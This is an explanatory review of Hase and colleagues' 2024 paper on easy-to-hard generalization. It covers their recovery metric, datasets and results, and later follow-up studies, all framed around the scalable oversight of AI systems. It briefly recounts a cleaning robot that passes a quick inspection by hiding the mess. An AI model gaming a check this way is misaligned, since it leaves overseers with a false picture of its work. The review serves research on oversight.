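# Easy-to-Hard Generalization as Evidence for Scalable Oversight: Hase et al. (2024)

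## What is easy-to-hard generalization, and how did the paper measure it?

Easy-to-hard generalization is how well a model does on hard test questions when all of its labelled examples were easy. AI safety researchers study it because people can check an AI system's work on simple tasks, but their checks become slow, expensive and unreliable as the tasks get harder. This would be less of a problem if training on the tasks people can check also improved performance on the harder ones.

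Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* that language models largely generalize from easy training data to hard tasks. Training on easy examples usually gave 70% to 100% of the benefit of training on hard ones. Peter Hase, then a doctoral student at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, where Mohit Bansal also worked, did the research as an intern with Peter Clark and Sarah Wiegreffe at the Allen Institute for AI. The institute announced the work on January 16, 2024 (Hase, 2024, *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data*), and the paper appeared that August in the proceedings of the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

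### The scalable oversight problem

Suppose a laboratory wants to train a model on graduate-level physics. People who hold a PhD or are studying for one can get as many as 40% of sufficiently specialized problems wrong, even though the problems have objective answers. Hase and colleagues take that figure from the work behind GPQA, a benchmark of graduate science questions. An answer key written by such experts would contain many errors, and training on it would reward the model for reproducing them. Hiring more experts to cross-check the key costs more and may still leave mistakes. This is a case of scalable oversight, the problem of giving an AI system a good training signal on tasks where people struggle to tell whether its output is correct.

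Dario Amodei and colleagues illustrate the problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with a simpler example, a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, its reward would reflect how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody has hours to spend on every training example, so the designers use a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible, which the robot can pass by hiding the mess. A user who did spend the hours could judge the office well, but with the physics questions, extra hours may not be enough.

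Researchers can respond in broadly two ways. They can improve the evaluator's judgement on hard tasks, for instance by having a second model criticize the first model's answer or by splitting a task into parts that a person can check. Or they can supervise the model only on tasks people can already judge, and rely on it to generalize to harder ones. In *scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Ansh treats these as two approaches to one problem that researchers should mix freely. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, also expected to combine them, but in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* he called relying on generalization alone a "leap of faith", because nobody can check whether it worked on the tasks that matter.

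Ansh and Leike use "scalable oversight" only for the first response, while Hase and colleagues use it for the problem itself, which they suggest may be easier than people had thought.

They expect the second response to work because of pretraining, the initial stage in which a language model learns from a vast body of text. A pretrained model may already have learned a good deal of college physics. If so, a few easy labelled examples would not need to teach it physics, only to get it to use knowledge or skill it already has, which is called elicitation.

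### The Supervision Gap Recovered

To test this, the researchers need hard questions whose answers they do have. They pretend otherwise, fit the model to easy questions, and bring out the hard answers only for grading. The score means little without something to compare it with, so they take two further measurements on the same hard questions. For the lower one they ask the model with no labelled examples at all, which gives the zero-shot baseline, or "Unsupervised" in the paper's terms. For the upper one they fit the model to hard labelled examples, the kind that would be scarce or unreliable in practice. The Supervision Gap Recovered, or SGR, is then

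SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

where each term is accuracy on hard test questions. An SGR of 0% means that easy examples did no better than none, and 100% means that they did as well as hard ones.

For example, Llama-2-70b, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023, scored 48.3% zero-shot on college-level science and mathematics questions. It scored 53.5% with ten high-school questions and answers in its prompt, and 53.6% with ten college ones. Easy examples therefore added 5.2 points and hard examples 5.3, which gives an SGR of about 98%. Hase and colleagues, who had the unrounded results, report 97%.

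In this example, the model got almost half of the questions wrong despite an SGR near 100%, on a test where guessing would earn 25%. The "Hard" score is a limited ceiling because it reflects only ten hard examples, not the best result possible with plentiful hard data. Because the whole gap is 5.3 points wide, a change of half a point in the "Easy" score would move the SGR by about nine percentage points.

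### Datasets and measures of hardness

The questions came from four public datasets:

- ARC contains 4,521 multiple-choice science questions from US schools, for grades 3 to 8.
- MMLU-STEM-5 is a selection of 1,746 multiple-choice questions from the larger MMLU benchmark, in mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry and computer science. Of these, 1,143 are at high-school level and 603 at college level.
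- StrategyQA has 2,290 yes-or-no trivia questions that require the combination of several facts. Always giving the commoner answer would score 53.9%.
- GSM8k has 8,792 grade-school arithmetic word problems with no answer choices, so guessing earns nothing.

A question may be hard because few people have the training for it, because it takes a long time, or because experts disagree about the answer. Hase and colleagues used six human measures of hardness, which capture parts of this: school or college level, an expert's difficulty rating, the type of thinking required, question length, answer length, and the number of reasoning steps. The type of thinking follows Bloom's taxonomy, a scale from educational psychology that runs from remembering a fact to evaluating an argument.

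The seventh measure, minimum description length, is calculated from language models' predictions. The researchers trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on sets of 5 to 900 examples, then averaged the probability that the models assigned to the right answer. For the prompting experiments, they used the same models without training. A question with a low average counts as hard. The small models stand in for people who cannot label questions that a stronger model might be able to solve.

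The cutoffs between easy and hard were as follows. Questions in between counted as medium, and the main comparison left them out.

| Dataset | Measure | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School grade | 3–5 | 8 |
| ARC | Expert rating (1–3) | 1 | 3 |
| ARC | Bloom skill (1–5) | 1–2 | 4–5 |
| MMLU-STEM-5 | Level | High school | College |
| StrategyQA | Reasoning steps | 1–2 | 4–5 |
| GSM8k | Reasoning steps | 2–3 | 6–11 |
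| Wherever available | Question length, answer length, description length | Bottom 30% | Top 30% |

The researchers confirmed that Llama-2-70b's accuracy fell as questions got harder on nearly every measure, though answer length in MMLU was an exception. Yet the measures correlate only weakly with one another. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Hase explained part of the reason. The teachers who rated the ARC questions from 1 to 3 were grading difficulty within a school year, because an exam has to separate stronger pupils from weaker ones. A hard third-grade question can therefore get a higher rating than an easy eighth-grade one. More generally, a question may need long reasoning about everyday facts, or a single step from a very obscure fact.

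A similar pattern across several loosely related measures of hardness is better evidence than a strong pattern on one, because a finding that held only when "easy" meant "short" would have little to do with oversight. But a training set that is easy by one measure can include questions that are hard by another. Some questions from grades 3 to 5 may demand careful analysis, for example, and the model may be learning from those.

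It is unclear from the data which kind of hardness matters most, because no dataset came with every measure, so changing the measure often meant changing the subject and format too. Hase told Filan that he had tried to separate these factors with regression models but would not draw confident conclusions from them. Some later studies avoid hand-picked measures by using item response theory, which estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together from a table of right and wrong answers.

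### Fitting the models

Hase and colleagues gave the models labelled examples using three methods. They call all three methods "finetuning", although the first two leave the model unchanged.

The simplest method is in-context learning, which places solved examples in the prompt: ten for ARC and MMLU, eight for StrategyQA and GSM8k. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the choice to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer. One college computer science question was how many time units six assignments need when as many processors as necessary can run in parallel. With no examples, Llama-2-70b put 32.3% on "1" and 22.2% on the correct answer, "3". With four high-school examples in the prompt, it ranked the correct answer first, at 27.1% against 26.7% for "2". For StrategyQA and GSM8k, the examples usually included worked reasoning, and the model wrote out its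 own reasoning before answering.

The second method, a linear probe, is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations while the model stays fixed. It scores each answer choice by taking a weighted sum of the activations for that choice, using learned weights, and picks the choice with the highest score. The third, QLoRA, is a form of finetuning that uses little memory because it compresses the model and trains only a small set of added weights.

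The researchers trained the probe and QLoRA on 160 questions each, very few by the standards of the field, because hard questions were scarce. A fair comparison needs equal numbers of easy and hard training examples, and MMLU-STEM-5 has only 603 college questions, so a larger training set would have left too few for testing. The researchers ran each experiment with five random seeds. Each seed drew a different set of training examples and left the remaining questions for testing, so that one lucky draw could not decide the result. Most of the reported scores are for Llama-2-70b, with further runs on its smaller and chat versions and on two other open models, Qwen-72b and Mixtral-8x7b.

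### How this differs from weak-to-strong generalization

A month before Hase's announcement, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a study of a closely related problem. They asked how well a strong model does when it learns from a weaker model's labels, some of which are wrong. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained a much larger model on those labels. The small model represents a human supervisor, and the large one represents a future system more capable than people.

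The main difference is that Hase and colleagues use correct labels on easy questions only, while Burns and colleagues use flawed labels on questions of every difficulty. Hase described the two to Filan as ends of one scale. In his example, a labeller writes down a probability for each of four answers, putting all the weight on one answer when the question is easy and 25% on each when it is very hard. If the laboratory keeps only the confident labels, it has an easy-to-hard problem, and the test questions may differ too much from the training questions. If it keeps the labeller's best guess on every question, it has a weak-to-strong problem, and the model may learn the labeller's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that a model could largely avoid learning random errors but tended to copy errors that followed a pattern it could easily predict.

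The easy-to-hard version assumes that labellers know which questions they can answer. An expert who is confidently wrong would add bad labels to the supposedly clean set.

The two teams also measured success from different starting points. Burns and colleagues report the performance gap recovered, or PGR, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes out as

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

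Here "weak" is the small supervisor's score, "weak-to-strong" is the large model's score after training on the supervisor's labels, and "strong ceiling" is the large model's score after training on correct labels. The formula does not include the large model's zero-shot score.

The choice of baseline can change the result considerably. Llama-2-13b, given college examples, scored 39.6% on the college questions. If that score replaced the zero-shot baseline in the earlier calculation, Llama-2-70b with no labelled examples would already have "recovered" 62% of the gap, because it is the better model. A weak-model baseline suits Burns and colleagues' question of how much people gain by supervising a stronger system instead of doing the task themselves. Measuring what the easy labels contribute requires subtracting the model's zero-shot score, which is what it could do without them.

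A chess experiment in the appendix to Burns and colleagues' paper illustrates the same point with clean labels. Finetuning models on only easy puzzles raised their accuracy over the full range of puzzles above the zero-shot level, but their accuracy on the hardest puzzles stayed about the same or fell slightly.

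## What did the experiments find, and how firm are the numbers?

On most of the hard questions, Llama-2-70b did nearly as well with easy examples in its prompt as with hard ones. The most precise result is for ARC science questions sorted by school grade. In slides on the work, Hase and colleagues report that the model got 83.1% of the eighth-grade questions right with no examples, 89.7% with examples from grades 3 to 5, and 89.9% with eighth-grade examples. Easy examples therefore produced about 97% of the improvement that hard ones did.

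### Recovery on hard questions

Hase and colleagues summarize six such results as a Supervision Gap Recovered of 70% to 100%. The table below adds the 95% confidence intervals from the published paper. The p-value is the chance of seeing a benefit at least this large if easy examples gave no benefit.

| Dataset and measure | SGR | 95% interval | p-value | Hard test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
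| ARC, school grade | 96% | 86% to 106% | below 0.0001 | 1,588 |
| ARC, expert rating | 98% | 62% to 134% | 0.0033 | 1,588 |
| ARC, Bloom skill | 100% | 80% to 120% | below 0.0001 | 1,588 |
| MMLU, high school or college | 97% | 38% to 156% | 0.0158 | 603 |
| StrategyQA, reasoning steps | 72% | −21% to 165% | 0.0788 | 427 |
| GSM8k, reasoning steps | 79% | 19% to 139% | 0.0125 | 333 |

Outside ARC, the intervals are very wide. On MMLU, easy examples may have recovered little more than a third of the gap, or they may have been 50% more effective than hard ones. On StrategyQA, the interval extends below zero, so easy examples may not have helped at all. Hase and colleagues describe all six results as statistically significant, but the StrategyQA p-value is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

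The p-values also test only whether easy examples were better than no examples. The paper is notable for a stronger claim, that easy examples were nearly as good as hard ones. Support for that claim depends on the lower end of the interval, which reaches 80% in only two of the six rows, both from ARC. The three ARC rows draw on the same pool of questions, so they are not three independent confirmations.

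Small test sets are one reason for the uncertainty. On StrategyQA, the model scored 60.9% with no examples, 66.2% with easy ones and 68.3% with hard ones. The difference between easy and hard is about nine questions out of 427. The researchers calculated the intervals by resampling both the test questions and the five random seeds 100,000 times, so the intervals also reflect luck in the choice of examples. When they tested on questions of every difficulty, the intervals narrowed to ±27 percentage points for MMLU, ±32 for StrategyQA and ±39 for GSM8k, and the SGRs ranged from 87% to 100%. But those tests include many easy questions, so they are weaker evidence about oversight.

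The results look firmer when measured in accuracy points. Hard examples improved the MMLU score by only 5.3 points, so even at the bottom of the interval, using easy examples instead would give a score roughly 3 points lower. The MMLU data are much stronger evidence that easy examples lost little accuracy than that they recovered any particular percentage of the gap.

### Where easy examples recovered less

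Models generalized less well from easy to hard problems on GSM8k, a set of arithmetic problems. Llama-2-70b solved 23.7% of the problems that needed six or more steps when its prompt contained examples with two or three steps, and 28.2% when it contained hard examples. Finetuning with QLoRA gave an SGR of only about 50%. Hase told Filan, with some caveats, that the gap seemed to grow on reasoning tasks when the supervision consisted of short, simple problems.

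Even the 79% for prompting may overstate how well the easy examples worked, because the zero-shot baseline was so low. With no examples and a template that told it to reason step by step, the model solved 4.8% of GSM8k problems across all difficulties. A better zero-shot prompt would have raised the baseline and lowered the SGR. If the baseline on hard problems had been 15%, for instance, the same two scores would have given an SGR of 66%.

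Hase and colleagues point out that the model did equally well on GSM8k as a whole when prompted with easy or hard examples, scoring between 45% and 46%. But with eight examples drawn from all difficulty levels, it scored 56.2%. Easy examples therefore matched a hard-example ceiling that was about ten points below what the model could do with a mixed prompt.

The choice of method also mattered on other datasets. On MMLU, the SGR was 98% with prompting, 69% with a linear probe and 74% with QLoRA. On StrategyQA, it was 72%, 61% and 69%, respectively. On ARC, it was at least 97% with all three methods. Prompting was also the most accurate method on MMLU, so a lower ceiling does not explain its higher SGR there.

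The researchers also sorted questions by question length, answer length, and minimum description length, the measure based on smaller models' predictions. They plotted accuracies for ten of these comparisons but did not report SGRs. Applying their formula to the plotted accuracies gives SGRs from 43% to 116%, with eight of the ten between 67% and 84%. These recoveries are still substantial, but most are below the near-100% results for school grade. The lowest is for StrategyQA questions sorted by length, where easy examples raised accuracy from 60.7% to 64.2% and hard ones raised it to 68.8%.

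Description length is especially important because it stands in for a supervisor who cannot answer the hard questions. On MMLU, examples that were easy by this measure did better than hard ones, at 48.1% against 46.6%. On StrategyQA they did 17 points worse, at 66.6% against 83.6%. Part of that gap may reflect a shortcut. For example, if the small models leaned towards "yes", the questions they found hard would mostly have the answer "no", and a prompt full of hard examples would reveal that pattern. The zero-shot score of 26.9%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, is consistent with this explanation but does not establish it.

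Hase and colleagues then widened the distance between training and test questions. They kept the college-level MMLU questions as the test and took easier examples from ARC:

| Examples in the prompt | Llama-2-70b accuracy | SGR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 0% |
| Third grade | 51.3% | 57% |
| Eighth grade | 52.2% | 74% |
| High school | 53.5% | 97% |
| College | 53.6% | 100% |

The decline is orderly, but training on third-grade examples and training on college examples give results only 2.3 points apart, about 14 of the 603 questions. Mixtral-8x7b showed a similar decline. For Qwen-72b and the chat version of Llama-2-70b, third-grade examples still recovered more than 80% of the gap by the same formula. The comparison also changes subject matter as well as difficulty, since ARC has school science questions while the MMLU selection includes mathematics and computer science. The researchers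 concluded only that performance "may begin to decline" once the gap between training and test difficulty is large enough. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), which used finer difficulty scales, found a significant decline as that gap grew.

### Model size and the instability of the SGR

Hase and colleagues repeated the MMLU experiment with three sizes of Llama-2 to see whether easy examples worked less well in larger models. That trend would make oversight harder as AI systems improved.

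| Model size | No examples | High-school examples | College examples | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 31.2% | 35.8% | 35.4% | 110% |
| 13 billion | 38.0% | 39.2% | 39.6% | 75% |
| 70 billion | 48.3% | 53.5% | 53.6% | 97% |

Accuracy with easy examples was within 0.4 points of accuracy with hard examples at every model size, although the middle model looks clearly worse than the others on SGR alone. The 13-billion-parameter model's SGR was 75% because hard examples raised its accuracy by only 1.6 points, about ten questions, while easy examples raised it by 1.2. Three more correct answers with easy examples would have raised the SGR to about 106%, and three fewer would have lowered it to about 44%.

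The SGR generally magnifies minor differences when hard examples add little, and it becomes meaningless when they add almost nothing. In one of the paper's supplementary experiments, on StrategyQA without written reasoning, Llama-2-70b scored 60.9% with no examples, 67.5% with easy ones and 61.0% with hard ones. The formula would give an SGR of 6,600%, but the useful finding is that the hard examples did not help.

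Easy supervision therefore showed no sign of weakening between 7 and 70 billion parameters, but the size experiment could not have detected a modest trend. The examples also contributed little compared with the model itself. Moving from the smallest model to the largest raised the zero-shot score by 17.1 points, while no set of examples added more than 5.3.

### When hard labels cost more or contain more errors

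The main experiments compare equal numbers of correctly labelled easy and hard questions. But labels for hard questions tend to cost more and be less reliable, so a laboratory might do better by collecting labels for easy ones, even if each is slightly less useful.

In the cost experiment, Hase and colleagues trained linear probes on 10 to 320 questions and assumed that a hard question costs twice as much as an easy one, so a budget for 20 hard questions would buy 40 easy ones. At equal cost, training on easy data gave higher accuracy on hard questions more often than not.

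The two-to-one ratio is an assumption. The researchers support it by noting that MMLU-STEM-5 has almost twice as many high-school questions as college ones, but the number of questions in a benchmark is weak evidence of what they cost to write and label. The true ratio could be much higher for graduate-level work, which would strengthen the case for easy data.

The label-noise experiment used the same ratio for errors, with hard questions mislabeled at twice the rate of easy ones. The researchers trained linear probes on the data and tested them on college MMLU questions. Probes trained on easy data did better once about 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. The researchers considered such rates plausible because experts score an estimated 89.8% on MMLU and at most 72% on GPQA, a graduate-level benchmark. The experts' error rate is more than twice as high on GPQA,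 but this compares two whole benchmarks, not high-school questions with college ones.

Both experiments relied on linear probes, which were less accurate than prompting on MMLU. The noise result also covers only multiple-choice questions, where a wrong label has nothing correct in it, whereas a worked solution can reach the wrong answer after many correct steps. *Guiding Through Complexity*, a study of hard mathematics problems, found that training on flawed solutions to hard tasks could give better results than training on perfectly correct solutions to easier subtasks, even when 90% of the final answers to the hard tasks were wrong. The share of wrong steps mattered more than the share of wrong final answers. When two datasets had the same rate of wrong final answers, a difference in their rates of wrong steps could lead to a 30% gap in accuracy on the MATH benchmark.

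Discarding imperfect hard data could therefore worsen a laboratory's results on tasks with long solutions. The same study found that combining the hard data with supervision on the subtasks notably improved performance, so a laboratory can use both.

### What did the easy examples do?

Hase and colleagues propose that the results come from elicitation, with easy examples bringing out knowledge the model already has, largely regardless of how hard the test question is. The examples might, for instance, lead the model to rely on its internal representations of whether a statement is true. If the model represents truth similarly for easy and hard statements, easy examples would be enough to make it use that representation.

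This would explain why so few examples sufficed. On ARC and MMLU, ten examples in the prompt gave better results than training a probe or fine-tuning with QLoRA on 160. It might also explain why the results look so different from earlier research on compositional generalization, where neural networks often failed on problems that required combining known steps in ways absent from their training data. Hase and colleagues suggest that Llama-2-70b did better because it had learned much more in pretraining than the older networks.

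A less interesting explanation is that the examples merely showed the models the format of the task, which is four options with one correct answer. To test this, the researchers had ChatGPT write trivial questions in the same format as the real ones, such as which of cheese, an apple, a carrot and bread is usually yellow, or what people use to wash dishes. They put these in the prompt and tested the models on hard questions, without written reasoning.

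| Test and model | No examples | Trivial | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama-2-70b | 48.8% | 52.7% | 54.0% | 53.6% |
| MMLU, Mixtral-8x7b | 48.6% | 53.0% | 56.6% | 55.9% |
| StrategyQA, Llama-2-70b | 60.9% | 65.3% | 67.5% | 61.0% |
| StrategyQA, Mixtral-8x7b | 57.8% | 63.8% | 66.9% | 65.6% |

On MMLU, trivial questions recovered about 81% of the gap between no examples and hard examples for Llama-2-70b, and about 60% for Mixtral. Hase and colleagues do not report these percentages, which come from applying their SGR formula to the accuracies they plotted. Hard examples did not help Llama-2-70b on StrategyQA, so easy examples are a fairer comparison across all four rows. Trivial questions gave 55% to 75% of the improvement that easy ones did. Hase gave Filan a similar estimate, "probably somewhere around half", and called the result a little noisy.

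Hase and colleagues reply that format cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy varied with the hardness of the examples even though all the prompts shared a format. In three of the four rows, the best set of examples beat the others by a statistically significant margin. This is a good argument that the models learned more than the format, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement required real subject matter. The table suggests that less than half of it did.

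The trivial questions also change how the wider-gap results look. They raised Llama-2-70b's score on college questions by 3.9 points, while third-grade science questions raised it by 3.0 and eighth-grade ones by 3.9. For Mixtral, trivial questions added 4.4 points and third-grade ones 4.2. The runs were separate, and differences this small could be chance, but there is no sign that third-grade science taught or elicited anything that the trivial questions did not. In an earlier version of the paper, Hase and colleagues answered the format objection by arguing that the models must be truly generalizing, because ARC examples helped on MMLU, a different dataset. But the prompts for both datasets used the same template, so the improvement could still have come from learning the format.

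Hase told Filan that he thinks the examples both get the model to answer truthfully and indicate the kind of task, such as college-level biology. Trivial questions could do the first, and high-school biology questions could do both. If he is right, the success of the trivial prompts is partly evidence for elicitation, because answering truthfully involves more than following a format. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the format from the effect of the true answers, because every trivial example had both.

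## Have later studies found the same thing?

Later studies have only partly confirmed the result. They found that training on easy questions can help a model with somewhat harder ones, but several found that the benefit shrinks as the gap in difficulty grows, and that it disappears in some settings.

The most detailed later study is *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, which Yeganeh Kordi and colleagues at Brown University and Harvard posted in November 2025 and published in March 2026. They present their results as a challenge to Hase and colleagues. The results do conflict, but less than they appear to, because the two teams defined difficulty differently and compared their models with different baselines.

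### Ranking questions by the answers of thousands of models

Kordi and colleagues suspected that earlier studies disagreed partly because they relied on human ideas of difficulty. They instead used the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public record of how language models score on standard benchmarks. For each of six datasets, they collected the right and wrong answers of 4,354 to 5,870 models. The datasets were ARC, GSM8k, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), BBH (reasoning tasks that earlier models did badly on), MATH (competition mathematics) and MuSR (multi-step questions about long stories, such as murder mysteries).

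They then applied item response theory, which gives every model an ability score and every question a difficulty score. In the version they used, the Rasch model,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%. A fitting procedure finds the ability and difficulty scores that best match the whole table of answers. When every model has answered every question, ranking the questions by difficulty score gives essentially the same order as counting how many models got each one right. The researchers also tried more elaborate versions, but one placed questions that no model could answer near the middle of the scale.

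Refitting the difficulty ranking with a random quarter of the models gave almost the same order. Newer Qwen3 models that weren't used to make the ranking also did worse as the questions got harder.

Kordi and colleagues sorted each dataset by difficulty and split it into ten equal bins. They finetuned seven Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. They measured success as the change from each model's zero-shot accuracy.

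Models generally improved most on difficulty bins close to the one they had trained on. The gains shrank as the gap widened, and eventually accuracy could fall below the zero-shot baseline. This happened in both directions, so training on hard questions did not reliably improve accuracy on easy ones either.

The datasets differed a good deal:

- On MMLU-Pro, training on the easiest bin helped with neighbouring bins, but performance dropped off quickly in the harder half.
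- On BBH, training on the hardest bins made models worse at easy questions.
- On ARC, training made almost no difference, whichever bin the researchers used.
- On GSM8k, Qwen models generalized moderately well across difficulty levels, while Llama models showed no generalization for most bins.

Individual results are noisy. An ARC bin has 117 questions and a MuSR bin about 76, so one question changes accuracy by roughly one percentage point. The researchers also used only one random seed, whereas Hase and colleagues averaged over five. The overall pattern is more reliable than any one comparison because it recurred across model sizes and families.

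### Does this contradict Hase and colleagues?

On MMLU-Pro, a wider gap in difficulty probably explains the different result. Training on easy questions did little for performance on the hardest ones, even though training on harder questions often helped. Hase and colleagues had seen a slight decline when they widened the gap by training on third-grade questions instead of high-school ones. The later study sorted questions into ten bins by how difficult they were for models, which allowed much wider gaps.

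The ARC result is different because hard examples did not help either, so there was no benefit for easy examples to recover. Llama-2-70b, by contrast, had gained almost seven points on hard ARC questions from easy examples in its prompt. One likely reason for the gap is that Kordi and colleagues used instruction-tuned models, already trained to follow instructions and answer questions. If easy examples work mainly by elicitation, there is less left to elicit from these models. This can't be the whole explanation, because easy examples also worked well for the chat version of Llama-2-70b.

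The training method may matter too. Kordi and colleagues updated all of a model's weights over five passes through the data, which can damage skills the model already has. On MATH, training on the dataset's own solutions lowered every model's accuracy, so they replaced those solutions with correct ones written by Qwen and Llama models. Some of the drops below the baseline on other datasets could have a similar cause, regardless of how hard the training questions were. Hase and colleagues got their best results from prompting, which doesn't change the weights.

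Finally, calculating the Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR) requires a score for a model trained and tested on hard questions. Kordi and colleagues never test a model on the bin it was trained on, because it would already have seen the answers, so nobody can calculate an SGR directly from their results. The nearest substitute would be to treat a model trained on the second-hardest bin as the ceiling for the hardest one. Without a ceiling, a small gain over zero-shot accuracy could mean either that easy data failed or that no data would have helped much.

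### Hard for people or hard for models?

The two kinds of difficulty are only loosely related. Kordi and colleagues found that school grade in ARC correlated weakly with their ranking, and that most human measures in MMLU-Pro had no correlation with it or a negative one. The number of reasoning steps in GSM8k correlated more strongly, at 0.49.

ARC's hardest bin included a third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. Both Llama-3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got the question wrong. MMLU-Pro's easiest bin included a college question about classifying a new enzyme. Errors in the answer keys could explain some of these cases, but the researchers found no systematic mislabelling when they checked samples from the hardest bins.

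There is a good case for using human difficulty to study oversight, because a laboratory's clean training data will consist of questions that people find easy, and many of those will still be hard for models. In Kordi and colleagues' data, the questions at each level of human difficulty were spread roughly evenly across the ten bins of model difficulty. A training set that is easy in Hase and colleagues' sense may therefore cover most of the range of difficulty for models, which could be why it worked so well. Training on only the easiest bin discards the questions that people can label but models get wrong, which a laboratory would have no reason to do.

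The case for model difficulty is that this overlap may not last. As models improve, they will answer nearly everything that people find easy, and a growing share of the questions they still get wrong will be ones that people cannot label either. Training on an easy bin would then be the better simulation. Hase and colleagues' model-based measure, description length, also gave mixed results.

How hard a question is for humans determines which labels a laboratory can get, but how much a model can learn from those labels depends partly on how hard the question is for the model. The encouraging result holds only if difficulty for humans poorly predicts difficulty for models.

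### Do evaluators generalize better than solvers?

A laboratory could also train an evaluator on easy problems and use it to judge attempts at hard ones. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on MATH, whose problems are rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty. The researchers trained with solutions only for levels 1 to 3, then tested on 500 problems from all five levels. Their Llemma models, with 7 and 34 billion parameters, are now obsolete, but the comparison between solving and judging is still informative.

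Solvers trained only on easy problems scored nearly as well as solvers trained on problems of every difficulty. With the better of two training sets, the larger model scored 32.2% after training on easy problems and 35.4% after training on all difficulties.

The evaluators were reward models, which score a solution's individual steps, its final answer, or both. The larger Llemma model wrote 1,024 solutions to each problem, and each solution's vote for a final answer was weighted by the evaluator's score. The weighted vote reached 52.5% accuracy, compared with at most 46.0% for an ordinary majority vote over 256 solutions from a model trained on the same easy data. Weighted voting helped more on hard problems than on easy ones, so Sun and colleagues concluded that evaluators generalize better than solvers.

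A smaller experiment on programming problems had a similar result. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 3.3% of interview-level problems when it wrote a single program for each, and 10.7% when it wrote 16 and an evaluator trained on introductory problems chose among them.

The evidence is weaker for using an evaluator as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts by reinforcing those that score well. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

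| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning on easy solutions | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| Then reinforcement learning on easy problems, rewarding correct final answers | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
| Or reinforcement learning on all problems, with the easy-trained evaluator | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| Finetuning on solutions from all levels | 51.7% | 13.7% | 31.4% |

The overall score of 34.0% beat the previous best of 33.0% for reinforcement learning with supervision at every level. But nearly all of the improvement was on easy problems. Of the roughly 262 problems at levels 4 and 5, reinforcement learning with the evaluator solved only about two more than reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers to easy problems. The difference was about the same with the other training set.

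An evaluator can also respond to something other than correctness. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to recognize true statements about which of two numbers is larger, used it to judge harder material, and compared it with methods that use no labels. In one test, each method had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a GSM8k problem. When the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. On political claims, the probe's judgments matched the speaker's political leaning more closely than the facts, even though the question in the prompt was about the facts.

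The same kind of probe did well at spotting malicious computer commands. With Llama 3.1 70B, it ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one about 87% of the time. No label-free method exceeded 75% when at least 99% of its training examples were safe. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe did so only 67% of the time. So an evaluator trained on easy examples can generalize far beyond them, but its success on ordinary benchmarks is a poor guide to how it will behave when another feature stands out more than the truth.

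### Reinforcement learning on easy problems

Hase and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, which has since produced results on both sides.

Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, trained Qwen models on 802 simpler planning problems and tested them on more complex ones. Each problem listed the steps of a task, how long they take and which steps must come before others, and asked for the shortest possible completion time. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy on the harder problems the most. Training on a stronger model's written reasoning or on the model's own successful reasoning also helped, but plain supervised finetuning on only the questions and final answers did not.

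That contrast may be relevant to Kordi and colleagues' results, because their training examples for ARC and BBH also contained only a final answer, such as "B" or "False". A model trained on final answers alone has little chance to learn a procedure that it could extend to longer problems.

Training on easier Rubik's Cube puzzles also helps models solve harder ones, but less so as the gap in difficulty grows. Difficulty here is the number of rotations used to scramble the cube, which doesn't depend on people or models. In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026), a small Qwen model solved 45% of five-rotation cubes after training on three-rotation cubes, 19% after training on two-rotation cubes, and 12% after training on one-rotation cubes. *OMEGA* (2025) found a similar limit in mathematics. Reinforcement learning on the two lowest levels of complexity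 consistently improved results on the third, but the gains levelled off as problems became more complex.

Other studies found that hard problems were much more useful for training. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) measured a problem's difficulty by how often a model failed it before training. They trained models on either the easiest or the hardest tenth of GSM8k with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, and tested them on the ordinary GSM8k test set.

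| Model | Gain from easiest tenth (points) | Gain from hardest tenth (points) | Easy gain as share of hard gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 34.2 | 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 39.4 | 21% |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 37.3 | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 40.3 | 91% |

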